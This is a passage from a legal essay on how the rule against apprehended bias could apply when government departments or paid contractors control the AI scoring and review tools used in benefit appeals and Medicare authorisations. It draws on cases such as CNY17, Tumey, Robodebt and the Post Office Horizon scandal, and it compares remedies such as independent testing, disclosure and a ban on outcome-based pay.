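All five judges therefore accepted that a department can taint a review through what it puts in the file. They disagreed about how damaging the material had to be.

### Could a score or a summary do the same?

Suppose a department gives tribunal members a tool that scores each benefit appeal for fraud risk from 0 to 100. One claimant's appeal is about whether she had good cause to leave her job, which has nothing to do with fraud. She scores 83, largely because the department has often overpaid people in her postcode. If the members must consider the score and she never sees it, her case has all four features that Nettle and Gordon relied on.

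A score may also be harder to ignore than a bundle of emails. A reviewer who reads about a riot can see that it is irrelevant, but a tribunal member who sees only "83" can't tell how much of it comes from the postcode, and so has nothing specific to disregard. But a number lacks the vivid detail that makes an allegation memorable, and Edelman accepted that trivial prejudicial information will not always create a reasonable fear of bias. A court might well regard a score of 55 as trivial.

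Part of the dissent would help a claimant if the tool recommended an outcome. Kiefel and Gageler wrote that any communication from the secretary that looked like advice or opinion on the result would be "a matter of grave concern", partly because the secretary ranked so far above the reviewer. They did not think the 48 pages were such a communication. But a recommendation to refuse, produced by software that the department configured, is much closer to one and could trouble even judges who saw no problem with the 48 pages.

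The tool's summary can harm a claimant by leaving out evidence, such as a doctor's letter. But the reviewer has then learned nothing improper, so *CNY17* does not fit well, and the claimant would do better to argue that the tribunal ignored her evidence. If the tool misstates the law, a court can correct the error without finding bias. *CNY17* is most useful against irrelevant, damaging material that the claimant has never seen.

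A court would also have to decide how much the fair-minded observer knows about the tool. Before the High Court's judgment, Groves (2019) criticised the lower court in *A Reasonably Reasonable Apprehension of Bias* for giving the observer an expert's knowledge of very complicated legislation. Nettle and Gordon expected the observer to know only the key elements of the scheme. For an AI tool, those would presumably include who supplied it, what information it uses and what the reviewer sees, but not the mathematics. Otherwise a department could defend a tool with technical reassurances that almost no claimant could understand.

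### What scholars mean by bias

Much of the legal writing on biased AI is about discrimination or misplaced trust, which can occur even when a tool's supplier has no interest in the case. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) also discusses conflicts of interest, in which developers, owners or shareholders may care about the outcome of certain cases and shape a system to suit themselves. For instance, a developer might leave a line of unfavourable rulings out of a case-search tool, and a judge who relied on the tool would not notice. Peluso Lopes treats this as a threat to judicial independence under the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires courts to be independent of the parties as well as of the government.

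That argument is stronger for a government department, which is a party to far more cases than most software companies. But Peluso Lopes's discussion of impartiality is mainly about discrimination, such as that caused by training systems on data that reflect past racial prejudice.

*A Reasonable Apprehension of AI Bias* (Scassa, 2024) is also mainly about discrimination, despite its title, and explains early on that the legal test for apprehended bias is a different matter. Scassa suggests that the two subjects may overlap when an official regularly accepts a system's recommendations without thinking. That seems only partly right. An official who defers blindly to a tool from a disinterested supplier is careless, but does not favour either side. If one of the parties controls the tool, however, the same habit lets that party influence the result. This resembles the two-part connection Gageler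 described in *Isbester*, where a factor first affects a participant and then the outcome.

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that a British official who trusts software too much may break two rules of administrative law other than the bias rule. One forbids officials to fetter their discretion, for example by following a policy or a program without considering the case in front of them. The other forbids them to hand a decision to an outsider, such as a software developer, unless the law allows it. A claimant can use either rule without showing that anyone had a stake in the result, so these rules may be more useful than the bias rule in challenges to decisions by a department's own officers.

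Zerilli and colleagues studied public-sector AI in six countries and found that fairness problems caused by automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of them. Their checklist for buyers covers how to divide work between people and machines, but not who should write the specification or choose the supplier. It also advises effectively barring people from interfering with a machine's output where the machine is clearly better at part of a task. That may be sensible for adding up a claimant's wages, but a tribunal could not safely follow that advice on a disputed point, because if its members could not overrule the department's tool, the department would be deciding the point.

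### Paying a company when it refuses

The clearest financial conflict is in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies in six states have, since January 2026, reviewed requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

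GAO, the watchdog that works for Congress, describes the process in its decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). A doctor can ask a company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. If the company decides that a treatment doesn't meet Medicare's rules, the contractor that handles payments must refuse the claim.

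Under the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a company earns money when it turns down a request or claim and nothing when it approves one. The payment is a share of the money Medicare would otherwise have spent, with deductions for inaccurate or late decisions. Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews whichever way they decide.

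This looks a lot like *Tumey*, in which a mayor received a fee only when he convicted someone. In *Schweiker v McClure* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed private insurers to appoint the officers who heard disputes over some Medicare claims. The insurers paid those claims with federal money and had no proven financial interest in refusing them, so the court saw no reason to presume that their officers were biased. WISeR does give its companies such an interest, but unlike the mayor and the hearing officers, they do not hear the final appeal.

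As safeguards, CMS requires a clinician to confirm every refusal, lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like, and audits the decisions. A company gets only one payment per patient for each treatment, and loses it if the refusal is overturned on appeal.

These measures reduce the incentive to refuse but may not remove it. Suppose a refusal earns a company $500, and one wrongful refusal in five is later overturned. Wrongful refusals would still bring in $400 each on average, before the cost of handling resubmissions. If audits caught 5 percent of them, the company would have to lose about $8,000 each time it was caught to cancel the gain. CMS can impose bigger penalties, including expulsion from a programme that may run for six years, so the safeguards could work if companies believe CMS will use those penalties.

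Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies in the first three months. One company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. CMS told another that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) found widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients, in records released earlier in the same lawsuit.

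Hanson notes that the letters do not show that anyone lost treatment they needed. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. A backlog is poor evidence of financial bias, because a company earns nothing from a case it hasn't decided. Refusal rates would be better evidence, especially if CMS gave a random sample of the same requests to ordinary contractors and compared the results.

The pilot is still running. In June 2026 a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December.

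### Robodebt and Horizon

Two older scandals involved simpler software, but in each a public body relied on its own system to make accusations. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the ones when they had no work. The department then demanded repayment unless the person could prove the figure wrong.

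The government wanted the scheme to save money, and the department that ran it also claimed the debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department kept using the method and did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its rulings. Carney's rulings stayed unpublished, so other people with similar debts could not easily learn of them.

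In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Robodebt could be defeated without the bias rule because the calculation had no basis in law. The department's interest in savings may help explain why it continued the scheme after Carney's ruling.

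Britain's state-owned Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office accused the sub-postmasters who ran the branches of theft or false accounting. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. According to Peluso Lopes, more than 900 people were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015.

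The judges in those trials were independent, but they depended on evidence from one side's computer. For most of that period, English law presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it didn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In December 2019 a High Court judge in London, Peter Fraser, found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Earlier in the same litigation, the Post Office had used the bias rule to ask Fraser to stand aside because of his criticisms in a previous judgment, but he refused.

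In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or tell defendants about its problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, and a public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025.

### The government's reply

A statute can displace the bias rule, so a department would first argue that the legislature authorised the arrangement. But a statute that permits a department to use software does not require it to let one party control that software. The statute in *CNY17* severely limited applicants' right to be heard, but it also required the Authority to be "free of bias". Nettle and Gordon therefore held that the Authority's power to seek new information allowed it to ask for an applicant's comments.

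For WISeR, CMS relies on a law that lets it test new ways of paying for care and waive some legal requirements. The payment models it tests must aim to reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. That wording does not require a fee for each refusal. A federal statute also cannot override the constitutional guarantee of due process applied in *Tumey*, though a patient would first have to persuade a court that the guarantee covers a refused request. Separately, GAO has found that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that created the pilot before it took effect, although the health department maintains that the notice was only guidance.

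The department could also point out that a person makes the final decision. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument. Before sentencing a man to six years in prison, a judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence partly because the score was only one of several factors. Peluso Lopes objects that nobody can tell how much the score influenced the judge. People may also follow a tool they don't trust. Peluso Lopes cites interviews with more than a hundred Canadian legal practitioners, many of whom said that risk tools were unreliable but that using one protected them from blame.

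Human review offers more protection if the reviewer has enough time, sees the evidence before the tool's answer, and has nothing to gain from agreeing. Zerilli and colleagues report some evidence that people rely less on software when they must answer for their decisions or when someone warns them about its inaccuracy. But a Nevada referee answers to the department that bought the tool. Under WISeR, a clinician must confirm a refusal, but she does so as part of the company's own review, and the company earns money if she agrees. This requirement still gives patients some protection, because software alone cannot refuse a request.

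The right to appeal is a better defence when the appeal body starts again without the tool's output. But in *Ward*, the Supreme Court held that a later fair trial did not excuse a biased first one. Appeals also help only those who bring them. A WISeR patient can appeal once Medicare has refused a claim, but someone who gives up after the company turns down the initial request never has a claim to appeal. Robodebt continued even though people won appeals, because each ruling cancelled one person's debt and left the method in place.

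The necessity argument is the weakest part of the reply. In *CNY17* the minister argued that sending the case back would put the Authority in an "impossible bind", because the next reviewer would see the same 48 pages. Nettle and Gordon rejected this argument because the Authority had to return the documents and a different reviewer would hear the case. A department could likewise switch off a suspect tool and have someone new decide the appeal.

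A department with a large backlog may need software, but that doesn't mean the department itself must choose the software its reviewers use. In *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS justified WISeR partly by the experience of private Medicare plans, some of which reported almost instant approvals for straightforward requests. Such speed is a good reason to use the software but a poor reason to pay a company for refusals, because a company paid that way earns nothing from an instant approval.

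### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies deals with a different part of the conflict:

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The tribunal buys the tool | The department's control of the specification and supplier | The tribunal's own wish to clear its backlog |
| Independent testing before use | Hidden leanings and mistakes of law | Faults introduced by later updates |
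| Disclosure to the person affected | Secret scores and known faults | The person's inability to test the tool |
| No pay tied to outcomes | The supplier's profit from refusals | The supplier's wish to please its customer |

Having the tribunal buy the tool is the strongest safeguard, because the tribunal can then decide how to weigh a wrongful refusal against a wrongful payment. But the tribunal needs a budget that the department doesn't control. Nevada's referees could not easily buy their own tool, since they are part of the department. A tribunal should also be wary of buying the product that the department uses for first decisions, because a mistake in the original decision is likely to recur on appeal if both rely on the same model.

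Independent testing would catch a bias that does not show up in overall accuracy. The testers should use appeals that people outside the department have decided, and should count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. Tools A and B are both 92 percent accurate, but A wrongly refuses 15 percent of the people who ought to win and B only 5 percent. In a sample of 200 appeals that ought to succeed, A would wrongly refuse about 30 and B about 10, a difference testers would easily notice. Such a test would have exposed Robodebt quickly if it had included people with irregular earnings.

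Disclosure would have made the biggest difference in *CNY17*, where the applicant accepted that a chance to comment could have neutralised the risk. It would have helped the sub-postmasters too. A claimant should at least receive the tool's output, the personal information behind it and a list of known faults. Trade secrets need not prevent this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer could not get a phone contract after an automated credit check. The European Union's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used the personal data, and that a company claiming a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh the claim.

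But disclosure does not cure a conflict of interest that is already in the open, as *Isbester* showed.

A ban on pay tied to outcomes is the easiest remedy to write and check. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm's guide, describes WISeR's payments as a departure from laws that generally restrict linking a reviewer's pay to its coverage decisions. CMS could pay the companies for each review, as it pays its ordinary contractors, and add a bonus for accuracy, like the one in the Gujarat trial. A flat fee would still give suppliers some reason to refuse claims, because a department under pressure to save money may prefer to renew the contract of a supplier whose tool refuses more of them. The contract could counter this by requiring the department to base renewal on the errors that independent testers find, and to count wrongful refusals at least as heavily as wrongful payments.
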